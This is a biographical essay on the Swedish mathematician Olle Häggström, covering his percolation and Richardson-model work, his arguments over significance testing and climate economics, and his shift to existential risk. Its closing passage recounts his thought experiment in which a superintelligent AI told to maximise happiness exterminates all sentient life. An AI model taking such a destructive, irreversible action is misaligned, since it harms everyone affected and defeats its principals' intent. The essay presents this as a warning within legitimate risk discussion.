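# Olle Häggström: from probability theory at Chalmers to warnings about existential risk

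## Training, career and part in Swedish debates about science

Olle Häggström (born 1967) is a Swedish mathematician and professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Probabilists know him for his theorems about random networks and random growth. A rather separate group, people who study the long-term future, know him for his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) and his warnings about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. According to his Chalmers profile page, *Olle Häggström*, most of his research qualifications are in probability theory, and in recent years he has turned much of his attention to futurology, existential risk and AI safety. Before and during this shift, he spent many years arguing in the Swedish press about what separates good science from bad.

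Much of his mathematics concerns percolation. In one example, a link joins each pair of neighbouring points on an infinite square grid. Each link is open with probability *p* and closed otherwise, independently of the others, and open links join up into clusters. Every cluster is finite when *p* is below a value called the critical probability, but one cluster is infinite when *p* is above it. On the square grid, the critical probability is exactly one half. Häggström has worked on many variants, including dynamical percolation, in which the links switch between open and closed over time, and the two-type Richardson model, in which two infections compete for the same grid.

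According to Häggström's *Curriculum Vitae* (2012), he took a master's degree in electrical engineering in 1991 and a doctorate in mathematical statistics in 1994. Jeffrey Steif supervised his doctoral thesis, *Aspects of Spatial Random Processes*, at Chalmers. In 1997 Häggström became docent, a Swedish title roughly equivalent to associate professor, which recognises substantial independent research beyond the doctorate. The University of Gothenburg made him full professor in 2000, when he was in his early thirties, and he returned to Chalmers in 2002. The two universities run a joint department of mathematical sciences, and the University of Gothenburg's staff page, *Olle Häggström*, still lists him as professor. By the spring of 2012 he headed the department's division of mathematical statistics, had more than 80 peer-reviewed publications and had supervised seven doctoral students who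 completed their degrees. He is also affiliated with the Institute for Futures Studies, a research institute in Stockholm.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which chooses the Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry, elected Häggström to its mathematics class in 2004. In 2005 he shared the Rollo Davidson Prize with Neil O'Connell. Trustees in Cambridge have awarded it annually since 1976 to young probabilists, in memory of Davidson, a mathematician who died in 1970 at about 26, according to the Statistical Laboratory's *The Rollo Davidson Prize*. The Royal Society of Arts and Sciences in Gothenburg elected Häggström in 2006, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences did so in 2010. He remarked in his CV that after joining three royal societies he had joined the Swedish republican association for balance. He has also chaired the Swedish Mathematical Society, and in 2012 he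 sat on the scientific council for natural and engineering sciences at the Swedish Research Council, the state agency that funds much of the country's basic research.

Häggström's CV lists him as an "elected member" of the academies of sciences and of engineering sciences. His undated page at the Institute for Futures Studies, *Olle Häggström*, lists him as a "board member" of both. "Board member" is most likely a mistranslation, because the Swedish word *ledamot* is used for members of academies and of boards alike.

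### A habit of correcting people

In the same CV, Häggström admitted to "an urge, sometimes irresistible, to inform others when they are wrong". His first popular book, *Slumpens skördar* (2004, roughly "The Harvests of Chance"), is about probability. His second was *Riktig vetenskap och dåliga imitationer* (2008, "Real Science and Bad Imitations"). He also wrote for the daily newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, the ideas magazine *Axess* and the philosophy journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, where in 2008 he described flaws in probabilistic arguments both for and against the existence of God.

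Häggström liked to question the assumptions that connect mathematics to the world, as he did in his dispute with William Dembski, an American proponent of intelligent design. Dembski had used the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of theorems about search, to argue that Darwinian evolution could not have found complex organisms by stepwise trial. In a 2007 article in *Biology and Philosophy*, Häggström did not dispute the theorems but objected that applying them to evolution requires an assumption nobody has reason to believe, that the space of possible DNA sequences has no structure at all. Under that assumption, a small change to a working genome would be no more likely to produce another working genome than replacing it with a random sequence.

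In 2011 he started a blog, mostly in Swedish, called *Häggström hävdar* ("Häggström maintains"), and later a Substack newsletter. The blog covers a wide range of subjects. In February 2015 he wrote about global temperature records, the right to blaspheme after the attack on the artist Lars Vilks in Copenhagen, and the wit of Douglas Adams. Two months later, in *Vår oförmåga att ta till oss stora dödssiffror* (2015) ("Our inability to take in large death tolls"), he compared a Swedish ballad about one boy lost at sea with a limerick about the millions whom Lenin and Stalin killed, and admitted that only the ballad gave him shivers. He drew on psychologists who have studied this numbness, and asked how anyone could feel the loss of all future generations.

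### The quarrel over significance tests

Häggström is most clearly a statistician in his dispute over a method that researchers in psychology, medicine and economics use every day. He had set out his general view in a lecture at the European Congress of Mathematics in Krakow in July 2012, published as Häggström (2013), *Why the empirical sciences need statistics so desperately*. He argued that science needs statistics because people see patterns in noise and trust their own conclusions too much.

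To illustrate the first failing, he cited an experiment with two lamps that light up at random, the left one 80% of the time. Human subjects try to imitate the pattern by guessing left about 80% of the time, so they are right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Simpler animals end up choosing the left lamp every time and are right in 80% of cases. For the second, Häggström described a test in which people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, such as the area of Lake Michigan. Their ranges contain the true value less than 60% of the time. Statistical inference exists to guard against both errors, and Häggström defended it while arguing that many sciences use it incompetently.

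A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, usually the claim that some effect is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as extreme as the researcher's. If it falls below a threshold called the significance level, by convention 0.05, the researcher declares the result statistically significant. This procedure combines two older ideas, using the p-value to gauge evidence and making a yes-or-no decision at a level fixed in advance. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), combining them can still cause confusion, even in research on how people misunderstand p-values.

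In *Statistical significance is not a worthless concept*, Häggström (2013) uses the example of a blind tasting in which three quarters of the tasters prefer Percy-Cola to Crazy-Cola, two invented soft drinks. If four tasters were choosing by chance, three or more would favour Percy-Cola in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, a p-value of about 0.31. With 1,000 tasters, 750 of whom preferred it, the p-value would be about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹. The preference is equally large in both studies, but only the larger study gives good reason to believe in it.

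He aimed the example at two economists, Stephen Ziliak and Deirdre McCloskey, whose book *The Cult of Statistical Significance* (2008) he had reviewed with some admiration. They had examined 369 papers in the *American Economic Review* and found that 276 reported effects as significant without addressing whether they were large enough to matter, a practice they call sizeless science. Häggström accepted this criticism. In a Swedish review, *Statistikens vänner och kritiker* ("Friends and critics of statistics"), he wrote that a new drug needs a medically significant advantage as well as a statistically significant one. But in his 2010 review in English, he had also written that it would be a mistake to abandon the tests. Ziliak and McCloskey later listed the 2010 review among those in which, they said, no one had tried to defend the method.

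Both economists replied in the comments under his post. McCloskey compared his position to recommending the left wing of an aeroplane without the right. She wrote that a test is useless without attention to power (the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size) and to the consequences of being wrong. Häggström pointed out that he had explicitly asked for both statistical and subject-matter significance, and asked how she would tell the two cola studies apart without a test. Ziliak took up the question, granting that Häggström had not recommended ignoring effect sizes but saying that eight or nine of every ten journal articles do ignore them. He added that even a p-value of 0.31 may deserve action when lives are at stake, and said that Merck had treated a p-value of about 0.20 as meaningless in the case of its painkiller Vioxx. Häggström agreed that the decision depends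 on context, but maintained that he would never endorse Percy-Cola because three out of four tasters preferred it.

Ziliak's reply contained an error that Häggström let pass. Ziliak treated the p-value of 0.31 as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which it is not, and concluded that the odds were at least 2.2 to 1 that the effect was real. Häggström had been careless too. He had written that significance quantifies "how convinced we should be" that an effect is real, and a commenter objected that conviction depends on much besides the data at hand. In March 2015 Häggström withdrew the sentence and wrote instead that a p-value gives a first indication of how strongly the data set in itself counts against the null hypothesis, provided that the model's assumptions hold.

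In February 2015 David Trafimow and Michael Marks, the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, banned significance tests and confidence intervals from their journal. (A 95% confidence interval consists of the values that a test at the 5% level would not reject.) They objected that the tests do not give the probability of the null hypothesis. In *Intellectual suicide by the journal Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, Häggström (2015) called the decision "moronic". He agreed that many scientists confuse the probability of the data given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data, and used an example to show how much such probabilities can differ. In 2015, the probability that a randomly chosen Norwegian was the world chess champion was about one in five million, but the probability that the world chess champion was Norwegian was one.

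But Häggström argued that the tests never depended on that confusion. If the p-value is small, either the null hypothesis is false or something improbable has happened. The smaller the p-value, the greater the coincidence that a defender of the null hypothesis must accept. "No probabilities in - no probabilities out," he wrote. Anyone who wants a probability for the hypothesis itself needs Bayesian methods, which require a starting probability before the data come in.

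The either-or is sound, but it does not settle which half to believe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses about possible effects, of which 100 are true, with a power of 80% and a significance level of 5%. They will detect 80 of the true effects, and 45 of the 900 false hypotheses (5%) will come out significant by chance. So 45 of the 125 significant findings, or 36%, are false. With a power of 52%, the false share rises to about 46%. Someone who reads "p < 0.05" as "at most a 5% chance of error" underestimates that chance by a factor of seven or more in these examples, even though every test worked as designed.

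Häggström's fullest treatment of significance testing was *The need for nuance in the null hypothesis significance testing debate* (2017), much of which describes abuses of the method. In one example, Swedish researchers reported that the food supply of paternal grandmothers had affected their granddaughters' cardiovascular mortality, with a p-value of 0.016. But they had tested 24 combinations of relatives and conditions. Even if there were no real effects, 24 tests would yield on average 24 × 0.016 = 0.384 results with a p-value that low, so one such result is not very surprising. Häggström wanted scientists to treat significance at the 5% level as a hint worth following up. He thought that if they did, the many failures to replicate published findings might no longer deserve to be called a crisis.

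He then distinguished opponents of testing by what their views would require them to forbid. On the strong view, calculating a p-value is a conceptual error and can never be part of a valid scientific argument. Häggström thought the editors who had imposed the ban had refuted this view by urging psychologists to use larger samples, because working out how large a sample must be requires calculating the probability of a badly misleading estimate, and that probability is a p-value. A referee suggested using standard deviations instead. Häggström answered that inferring a small probability of serious error from a small standard deviation relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, and that applying it amounts to bounding a p-value.

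On the weak view, researchers may calculate p-values but must not report them in their papers. Häggström rejected this as a breach of scientific openness. He held the "very weakly" opposed position, that a paper is unacceptable if it offers only p-values and declarations of significance. He believed that virtually all professional statisticians agreed, and conceded that this is really a view about how to test well.

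The sorting works well against outright bans, but less well against reformers who would keep the tests and give them a smaller role. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017) proposed that significance testing should stop being the default in biomedical and psychological research, and that researchers who use it should justify the choice, register the study beforehand and publish power calculations and effect sizes. Häggström could accept most of these proposals. The remaining disagreement is about which method researchers should turn to first, and his argument that science cannot abandon p-values entirely does not settle it.

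The psychologist Geoff Cumming raised a more practical objection. He simulated repeated experiments on two groups of 32 people, with a true difference of half a standard deviation, and showed that p-values varied wildly from one repetition to the next. He recommended confidence intervals instead. Häggström noted that the power in this set-up is 0.52, so each experiment has about an even chance of reaching significance. Cumming regarded the set-up as typical of experimental psychology, and if he was right, many published studies in the field had similarly low power. Häggström implicitly accepted this when he recommended fewer studies with more subjects in each.

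The sceptics' blog Debunking Denialism was harsher. Its post *Debunking Statistically Naive Criticisms of Banning P Values* (2015) praised Häggström's work against climate pseudoscience and intelligent design, but called him an "inverse stopped clock" for his views on significance tests, mathematical platonism and artificial general intelligence. A sequel, *The Laughable Desperation of NHST proponents* (2015), lists objections, including that p-values depend strongly on sample size and that almost all null hypotheses are false anyway. The cola example answers the first, since p-values can distinguish four tasters from a thousand only because they depend on sample size. The second is stronger, because if hardly any effect is precisely zero, a large enough study will reject almost any null hypothesis, and the result is informative only when the researcher also reports the size of the effect.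 Häggström had been defending the rule that researchers should report both since 2010.

He was not alone in defending null hypothesis significance tests. *Is the call to abandon p-values the red herring of the replicability crisis?* (2015) lists earlier defences in psychology's leading journals. Calls to abolish the tests have not changed most scientists' habits either. *Trends in null hypothesis significance testing* (2024), a study of publication records, reports that the tests are more popular than ever overall, while their use in psychology, biology and statistics has held roughly steady. These figures measure how often researchers use the tests and don't show whether they have learned to use them better.

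### Economists and the climate

Häggström also debated climate change, where the dispute was different and concerned how far outsiders may judge a science. In 2008 he wrote about Stockholmsinitiativet, a Swedish group of climate sceptics, in *Folkvett*, a magazine for scientific scepticism. In a later essay he mentioned that he had spent much of the past year answering climate disinformation.

In 2009 the economists Marian Radetzki and Nils Lundgren published an article in *Ekonomisk Debatt*, a Swedish economics journal, with a title that referred to a "green fatwa". They argued that the climate threat was much less serious than people claimed, that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, worked badly, and that climate policy would greatly reduce welfare. Häggström replied with the bank economist Eklund and the climate scientist Rummukainen. Their article, *Ekonomer på villovägar* ("Economists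 gone astray"), challenged both the physics and the economics.

Radetzki and Lundgren had pointed out that the warming effect of carbon dioxide grows only with the logarithm of its concentration (each doubling adds the same amount), and inferred that further emissions would matter less and less. The three replied that researchers had long known this and that the curve does not flatten significantly at the concentrations that could be reached this century. On the economics, they objected that Radetzki and Lundgren had put the cost of climate policy at 2% of world output a year without giving a source, and had left out the cost of the damage that policy would prevent. Radetzki and Lundgren had also not mentioned the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future costs, although the result depends heavily on it. At 6% a year, damage worth 100 kronor a century from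 now counts as about 0.3 kronor today; at the 1.4% that the British economist Nicholas Stern had used, it counts as about 25. Häggström and his co-authors granted that a serious economist could argue for a higher rate than Stern's, but complained that Radetzki and Lundgren had offered no argument.

The two economists stood by their position. *Replik till Radetzki-Lundgren*, by Eklund, Häggström and colleagues, quotes their answer, in which they wrote that peer review is sometimes of doubtful value, that later research overturns most scientific knowledge, and that scepticism towards published results is therefore legitimate. They likened their opponents' view of the discount rate to practice in communist economies, and cited a study of falling ocean temperatures as evidence against the idea that the seas delay warming. Häggström's side, which the environmental economist Thomas Sterner had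 now joined, agreed that scepticism is proper but thought newspapers and blogs deserved more of it than reputable journals. They also quoted the ocean study, in which Craig Loehle had written that 4.5 years of cooling was not unexpected as a natural fluctuation and that the result might be an artefact. Their point about the study is hard to answer because it relies on a source Radetzki and Lundgren had chosen.

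Häggström and his co-authors welcomed work across disciplines, including by economists on climate science, and asked only that critics first read the literature. In April 2015 he was the outsider himself, when people dismissed warnings about AI because they came from physicists, philosophers or, in his own case, a statistician. Häggström replied that skill at building AI is not obviously the skill needed to judge where it will lead, and that researchers are often reluctant to see dangers in their own field. Climate sceptics say much the same of climate scientists. He could reply that the cases differ because climate science had models tested against decades of observations, while nobody, inside AI research or outside it, had observed a machine more capable than people in every area.

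## Two problems in probability theory: flickering networks and competing infections

In the years just after his doctorate, Häggström helped to invent dynamical percolation, in which the links of a network flicker on and off, and the two-type Richardson model, in which two infections compete. Probabilists still study both models. In the 1990s, Häggström and a colleague conjectured under what conditions both infections can keep growing forever, and three other mathematicians proved the conjecture for the plane in November 2026.

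### Dynamical percolation

In 1995 Steif, Häggström's former thesis supervisor, gave a lecture at the Mittag-Leffler Institute outside Stockholm, where the French mathematician Paul Malliavin asked him a question. Steif writes in *A survey of dynamical percolation* (2009) that the question inspired him and Häggström to come up with the model. Itai Benjamini invented it independently. He had proposed it by 1992, according to Garban, Pete and Schramm in *The Fourier Spectrum of Critical Percolation* (2008). Häggström, Steif and Yuval Peres published the first paper on the model in 1997.

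Each link switches from closed to open at rate *p* and from open to closed at rate 1 − *p*, independently of the others. A rate of *p* means that the switch happens with probability about *ph* in a short time *h*. If a share *p* of the links is open, a share of about *p*(1 − *p*)*h* of all links closes during that time, and about the same share opens. A snapshot at any fixed time is therefore ordinary percolation with probability *p*. Each link is a very small Markov chain, a random process whose next move depends only on its present state. Häggström later wrote a student textbook on such processes, *Finite Markov Chains and Algorithmic Applications* (2002).

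At any fixed time, the network is an ordinary percolation, so on the square grid at the critical probability of one half, the probability that it contains an infinite cluster is zero. But an hour contains uncountably many moments, and an event that has probability zero at each of them can still happen at some point during the hour. A bus that arrives at a random moment between noon and one o'clock, for example, has probability zero of arriving at any particular instant, yet it does arrive. Probabilists call a time exceptional if the network then lacks a property that it has with probability one at any fixed time. Any exceptional times have total length zero, so an observer who chose in advance when to look would have probability zero of seeing one.

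Häggström, Peres and Steif showed that exceptional times can exist only at the critical probability. Below it, time can be divided into countably many intervals so short that all the links open at some moment during an interval are together too few to form an infinite cluster, so no infinite cluster ever appears. Above the critical probability, the same argument works with the links that stay open throughout an interval, which are enough to form an infinite cluster. At the critical probability, they constructed one network with no infinite cluster at a typical time but with exceptional times when one appears, and another with the reverse behaviour.

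These were artificial networks. For the ordinary grid in 19 or more dimensions, they proved that there are no exceptional times, using a theorem of Takashi Hara and Gordon Slade. Just above the critical probability, the chance that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster is at most proportional to the distance above critical. If one unit of time is divided into *n* intervals, the links open at some moment during a given interval have a density at most about 1/*n* above critical. The point therefore has a chance of at most *C*/*n* of belonging to an infinite cluster of such links, for some constant *C*. The expected number of intervals in which it does is at most *C*, however large *n* is. So there can be at most finitely many exceptional times, and a further argument rules those out.

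They also worked out what happens on trees in which all points at the same level have equally many branches. Let *w* be the expected number of points at level *n* with an open path to the root. Russell Lyons had shown that ordinary percolation produces an infinite cluster exactly when the sum of 1/*w* over all levels is finite. For exceptional times to exist, the sum of 1/(*nw*) has to be finite, which is easier to satisfy. If *w* grows like √*n*, the sum of 1/√*n* diverges but the sum of 1/*n*^1.5 converges, so the tree has no infinite cluster at any fixed time but has one at some exceptional times. Peres and Steif later found trees that have six infinite clusters at certain times but never seven. Häggström also studied the number of infinite clusters in ordinary percolation. In 1999 he and Peres proved, for a large class of highly symmetric networks, that if the infinite cluster is unique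 at one value of *p*, it is also unique at every higher value.

The plane was harder, because the bound of Hara and Slade fails there. On the triangular grid, where points rather than links open and close, the probability of belonging to an infinite cluster grows like the excess to the power 5/36, which rises very steeply at first. The counting argument then gives about *n* × *n*^(−5/36) = *n*^(31/36) intervals. This number grows without limit, so the argument allows exceptional times but does not prove that they exist. The exponent 31/36 is an upper bound on their Hausdorff dimension, a measure of size that can differ between sets of zero length. A single point has dimension 0 and a whole interval has dimension 1.

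Proving that exceptional times exist requires showing that the network has enough nearly independent chances to form an infinite cluster. At the critical probability, an open path may or may not cross a large square from left to right. If one redraws a small fixed fraction of the links at random, whether a crossing exists afterwards is almost independent of whether one existed before, provided the square is large enough. This property is called noise sensitivity. Oded Schramm and Steif measured it well enough to prove that the triangular grid has exceptional times, and that the set of these times has a dimension between 1/6 and 31/36. They came close to proving that the square grid has exceptional times too. Garban and colleagues completed that proof with sharper estimates and showed that the dimension on the triangular grid is exactly 31/36.

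### The two-type Richardson model

The other problem grew out of first-passage percolation, which John Hammersley and Dominic Welsh introduced in 1965 to describe a fluid flowing through a porous material. Each link in the network takes a random time to cross. The passage time between two points is the total along the fastest path, and researchers study the region the fluid has reached by time *t*. If the crossing times follow an exponential distribution, the time already spent waiting at a link does not affect how much longer it will take. The process then behaves like an infection in which each infected site infects each healthy neighbour at a constant rate and no site recovers. This is the Richardson model, named after Daniel Richardson, who studied it in 1973.

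Häggström and Robin Pemantle, then at the University of Wisconsin, added a second infection. Sites of type 1 infect each healthy neighbour at one rate and sites of type 2 at another, and a site keeps the type it first catches. Suppose the rates are 1 and 1.5, and a healthy site has two neighbours of type 1, one of type 2 and one healthy neighbour. The type 1 neighbours infect it at a total rate of 2 and the type 2 neighbour at a rate of 1.5. If the fourth neighbour stays healthy in the meantime, the site becomes type 1 with probability 2/3.5, or about 57%, after an average wait of 1/3.5, or about 0.29 units of time. The slower infection can therefore be more likely to take a site when it holds more of the neighbouring sites.

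One type can also win outright by surrounding the other. Suppose type 1 starts at one site and type 2 at the site immediately to its right. If type 1 makes the next six infections, in a suitable order, it occupies all four neighbours of the type-2 site, and type 2 can never grow again. Type 2 can surround type 1 in the same way. Both outcomes have positive probability whatever the rates, because a finite sequence of infections is enough to guarantee either one. Deijfen and Häggström (2007) explain in *The pleasures and pains of studying the two-type Richardson model* that coexistence, in which both types keep growing for ever, is much harder to study because no finite sequence of infections can guarantee it.

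In *First passage percolation and a model for competing spatial growth* (1998), Häggström and Pemantle proved that coexistence in the plane has positive probability when the two rates are equal. The infected sites of both types together then grow as in an ordinary Richardson model, and a site's type depends only on which of the two starting points had the faster path to it. Häggström and Pemantle showed that some sites arbitrarily far to the right catch the infection from the right-hand starting point with probability at least 0.532. By symmetry, the same holds for sites equally far to the left and the left-hand starting point. Two events that each have probability at least 0.532 must occur together with probability at least 2 × 0.532 − 1 = 0.064, so both infections reach arbitrarily far with at least that probability.

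The figure 0.532 came from an existing lower bound of 0.298 on the time constant, the average time per step that the infection takes to travel along an axis. The method works only if the time constant is above one quarter, and the bound is only slightly higher than that. Häggström and Maria Deijfen later wrote that the proof had "a very ad hoc flavor" and relied on a bound that "just happens to be good enough". In 2005 Olivier Garet and Régine Marchand, and independently Christopher Hoffman, found proofs that work in every dimension.

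The 1998 paper treated only equal rates, but Häggström and Pemantle included in its list of possible extensions the conjecture that coexistence has probability zero whenever the rates differ. This seems obvious, since a faster infection with unlimited time should surround a slower one. Deijfen and Häggström called the conjecture "no doubt true" in 2007, but nobody could prove it.

In 2000 Häggström and Pemantle proved, in every dimension, that coexistence is impossible for all ratios of the two rates except at most countably many. A ratio picked at random from an interval would therefore rule out coexistence with probability 1. But the theorem could not settle any ratio named in advance, so 1.5 or 1,000 might still be an exception. Deijfen and Häggström showed in 2006 that, although a more unequal contest might seem less favourable to coexistence, this is not true on every network. They constructed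 networks on which coexistence is possible at some unequal ratio and impossible at another ratio closer to 1. A proof that no unequal ratio is an exception therefore cannot assume that if coexistence is impossible at one ratio, it is also impossible at all larger ones.

In the same year they proved that, on a grid of any dimension, whether coexistence has positive probability depends only on the rates and not on where the infections start, as long as both starting sets are finite and neither surrounds the other. Häggström and Pemantle had already shown this in the plane for connected starting sets. Controlling finitely many crossing times can bring two processes with different starting sets to the same infected region, with the same types along its edge. Since the interior no longer affects the spread, the two processes have the same future from then on.

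Garet and Marchand showed that if the two types did coexist at unequal rates, the *stronger* type would occupy only a negligible fraction of space. Daniel Ahlberg, Deijfen and Hoffman then proved the conjecture for a half-plane in 2018, with both infections starting on its boundary line. If the stronger type survives there, it must hold an infinite stretch of the boundary, where it gets ahead of the weaker type and eventually surrounds it. This argument does not carry over to the full plane, which has no boundary line.

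### The proof for the plane

In November 2026, Amir, Elboim and Kozma proved the conjecture for the plane in *No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model*. They start from the fact that the outer edge of the infected region consists of two arcs, one for each type. If the stronger type ever gets well ahead, it will surround the weaker. The difficult case is one in which the weaker type has almost encircled the stronger, leaving it only a narrow, winding tunnel. The stronger type moves faster but has further to go, and by the time it reaches the end of the tunnel, the weaker type might have formed a longer one. It sounds absurd that this could go on for ever, since the weaker type grows at random, but they still had to prove that it can't.

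The argument turns on the width of the stronger type's frontier, its part of the outer edge. One half of the proof shows that if this width stays below about *T*^(1/4) up to a large time *T*, the weaker type will almost certainly enclose the stronger one. Take *T* to be 100 million, so that *T*^(1/4) is 100, and ignore constant factors. The progress of the stronger type then depends on the crossing times in a tunnel about 100 million long and 100 wide, which contains some 10^10 links. Now shorten all these crossing times by one part in 100,000. The average of 10^10 random times varies by about that much anyway, so the altered process is hard to distinguish statistically from the original. Yet the gains add up along the tunnel and carry the stronger type about 1,000 units further, which makes its frontier much wider than 100. In the altered process, every run in which the stronger type would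 have survived therefore produces a wide frontier. Because the two processes have almost the same probabilities, nearly all surviving runs of the original must produce one as well. (The actual proof uses slightly different powers, with a threshold of *T*^0.28, to make the errors vanish as *T* grows.)

The other half shows that once the frontier is much wider than *T*^(1/4), the stronger type almost certainly escapes and encloses the weaker. The proof needs a precise estimate of the region that a single infection, spreading at the weaker type's rate, would have reached by time *t*. Divided by *t*, that region approaches a fixed convex shape, called the limit shape. Enlarging the limit shape *t* times gives the region with an error of about √*t*, or 10,000 when *t* is 100 million, which is too coarse for a frontier a few hundred wide. Amir and colleagues instead take the random region at the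 slightly earlier time *t* − √*t* and use the limit shape to predict how far the infection spreads from each of its points in the remaining √*t*. The prediction now covers only 10,000 units of time, so the error falls to about √10,000, or 100. If the frontier is much wider than this, the stronger type establishes itself, moves outwards faster than the weaker type, and spreads round it from both sides until it meets itself on the far side.

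For the escape, they needed to know that the limit shape is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary, like a disc's and unlike a square's, has no flat stretches. The edge of the infected region is slightly ragged, so the stronger type may be in a dent with the weaker type bulging out on either side. If the limit shape had a flat stretch, the weaker type could spread at a slant across the mouth of the dent and advance outward as fast as it would by going straight ahead, but strict convexity makes its outward progress slower along a slant.

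Mathematicians had long believed that the limit shape is strictly convex, with no flat stretches, when crossing times are exponential, but they knew surprisingly little about the shape. Simulations suggested that growth is slightly faster along the axes than along the diagonals, and in 2007 Deijfen and Häggström noted that even this was unproven. Some other distributions of crossing times do produce flat stretches. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of strict convexity for the exponential case in the plane, along with many other results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems in the release. An unreleased model produced the results, and according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

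OpenAI's model also proved that the limit shape has no corners. In *Differentiability of the shape function in the planar corner growth model* (2026), Janjigian, Rassoul-Agha and Seppäläinen wrote that, apart from a few special cases, this question had been open since the growth model was introduced. They had Anthropic's model Claude adapt the proof to a related growth model, went through the draft line by line, and checked the result in the proof language Lean. In *Fluctuation bounds for rotationally invariant first-passage percolation* (2026), Armstrong and Bou-Rabee report answering an old question of Harry Kesten's about how much passage times vary, but only in directions where the shape's boundary satisfies a stronger curvature condition. Nobody has verified that condition for any distribution of crossing times.

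Amir and colleagues used AI far less. They wrote that humans generated all the main ideas of their paper, while ChatGPT produced the simulations, reviewed the text and simplified parts of three proofs. They were already writing a version that allowed for flat stretches when OpenAI made its announcement, and they say that strict convexity made the proof much simpler but is not crucial to it. Their theorem relies on OpenAI's until they publish the longer argument, which they intend to return to because it should also cover crossing times that are not exponential, where strict convexity is still unproved or even false.

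In three or more dimensions the conjecture remains open, although Häggström and Pemantle's theorem of 2000 limits any exceptions to a countable set of ratios. The proof in the plane relies on speeding up the stronger type in the single tunnel through which it can escape. This is difficult in higher dimensions because the stronger type can reach the outer edge through several branches that split and merge as they grow, and it may not be clear until much later which of them will lead to its escape.

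## From probability theory to existential risk, 2011 to 2021

On the introductory page of his Substack newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, Häggström explains why he changed subject. Proving "obscure theorems in probability theory" had been fun and had given him his own niche in academia, but in mid-career it no longer motivated him enough. He wanted work more clearly relevant to the real world, so he set out to identify the most crucial issues facing humanity. He wrote this account in 2023 or later, about a decade after the events, and it makes the change sound like a single decision.

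His publications show a slower change, which may have begun with his interest in the climate. The University of Gothenburg lists an article by him on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) from 2010 and one on human enhancement from 2011. In 2012 he co-wrote a paper on neural networks for a conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. In 2013 he wrote about the economic effects of an "intelligence explosion", the very rapid advance that might follow from recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. The article appeared in *Ekonomisk Debatt*, the journal that had published Radetzki and Lundgren on the climate. He was still publishing on percolation in 2013 and on models of how opinions spread in 2014.

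Häggström began blogging about the subject in the spring of 2013. *Superintelligence odds and ends*, his index of posts (Häggström, 2014), begins with one from 31 March on the economics of an intelligence explosion. Within six weeks he had also written about Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher at Oxford, and the American Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI risk. In July, Häggström (2013) wrote in *Sotala och Yampolskiy om katastrofala AI-scenarier* that nobody could say whether AI would ever reach human level, or whether it would take 10, 50 or 200 years. He still thought it would be unreasonably reckless to leave the matter out of the top five or so questions about the future.

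Readers often complained that he took wild scenarios too seriously, so in October of that year he invited a sceptic, the Uppsala mathematician David Sumpter, to write on the blog. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) imagined a man in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a chariot and predicts flying machines that destroy cities. The prediction eventually came true, but Sumpter thought the man's neighbours were right to call it nonsense, because the chariot was hardly evidence for it and made a four-wheeled wagon a far more probable next step.

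The next day, Häggström (2013) replied in *No nonsense* that he objected to excluding an intelligence explosion from serious scientific discussion, and was not trying to show that one was likely. Sumpter's comparison suits choosing what to build next, but anyone deciding what to guard against must also consider how bad each outcome would be.

On 17 March 2014 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences held a meeting on emerging technologies, with speakers including Anders Sandberg from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The announcement, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), warned against running "blindfolded at full speed into unknown and dangerous territories". Häggström (2014) used the same title for his editorial in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, which introduced papers that grew out of the meeting. The editorial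 is short and shows more about the people he was associating with than about any research of his own.

### *Here Be Dragons*

Häggström used the blindfold image again in his book *Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity*. Its abstract likened the prevailing attitude to scientific progress to "running blindfold and at full speed into a minefield" (Häggström, 2016). He argued that some advances could leave humanity worse off or extinct, and that people should try to map the dangers before they reach them. The book's topics include geoengineering, human enhancement, AI, nanotechnology, engineered diseases and messages to extraterrestrials. Enhancement, for example, can turn into an arms race. If height is an advantage only relative to others, parents may all feel compelled to buy growth hormones for their children even though nobody gains.

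One of his geoengineering examples is a proposal to pump sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. This cools the planet but leaves the carbon dioxide in place. The droplets fall out within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries, so people have to keep pumping. Suppose, with invented figures, that greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 3 degrees and the droplets offset 2 of them. If a war or an economic collapse stops the pumping, most of those 2 degrees will arrive within a decade or two, while people are already struggling with the war or collapse. Häggström worried that one generation would commit later ones to a task they could not safely abandon. The danger depends on how much warming the droplets offset, so it would be much smaller for a modest programme that could be wound down slowly.

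In another example, somebody instructs a superintelligent computer (an AI that far exceeds humans across the whole range of relevant abilities) to maximise happiness in the universe. The computer finds that sentient beings are happy less than half the time. If a typical being has 45 happy hours and 55 equally intense unhappy ones in every 100, it contributes minus 10 to the total, and killing it raises the total by 10. The computer therefore exterminates all sentient life, without malice or any error in its arithmetic, and brings the total up to zero.

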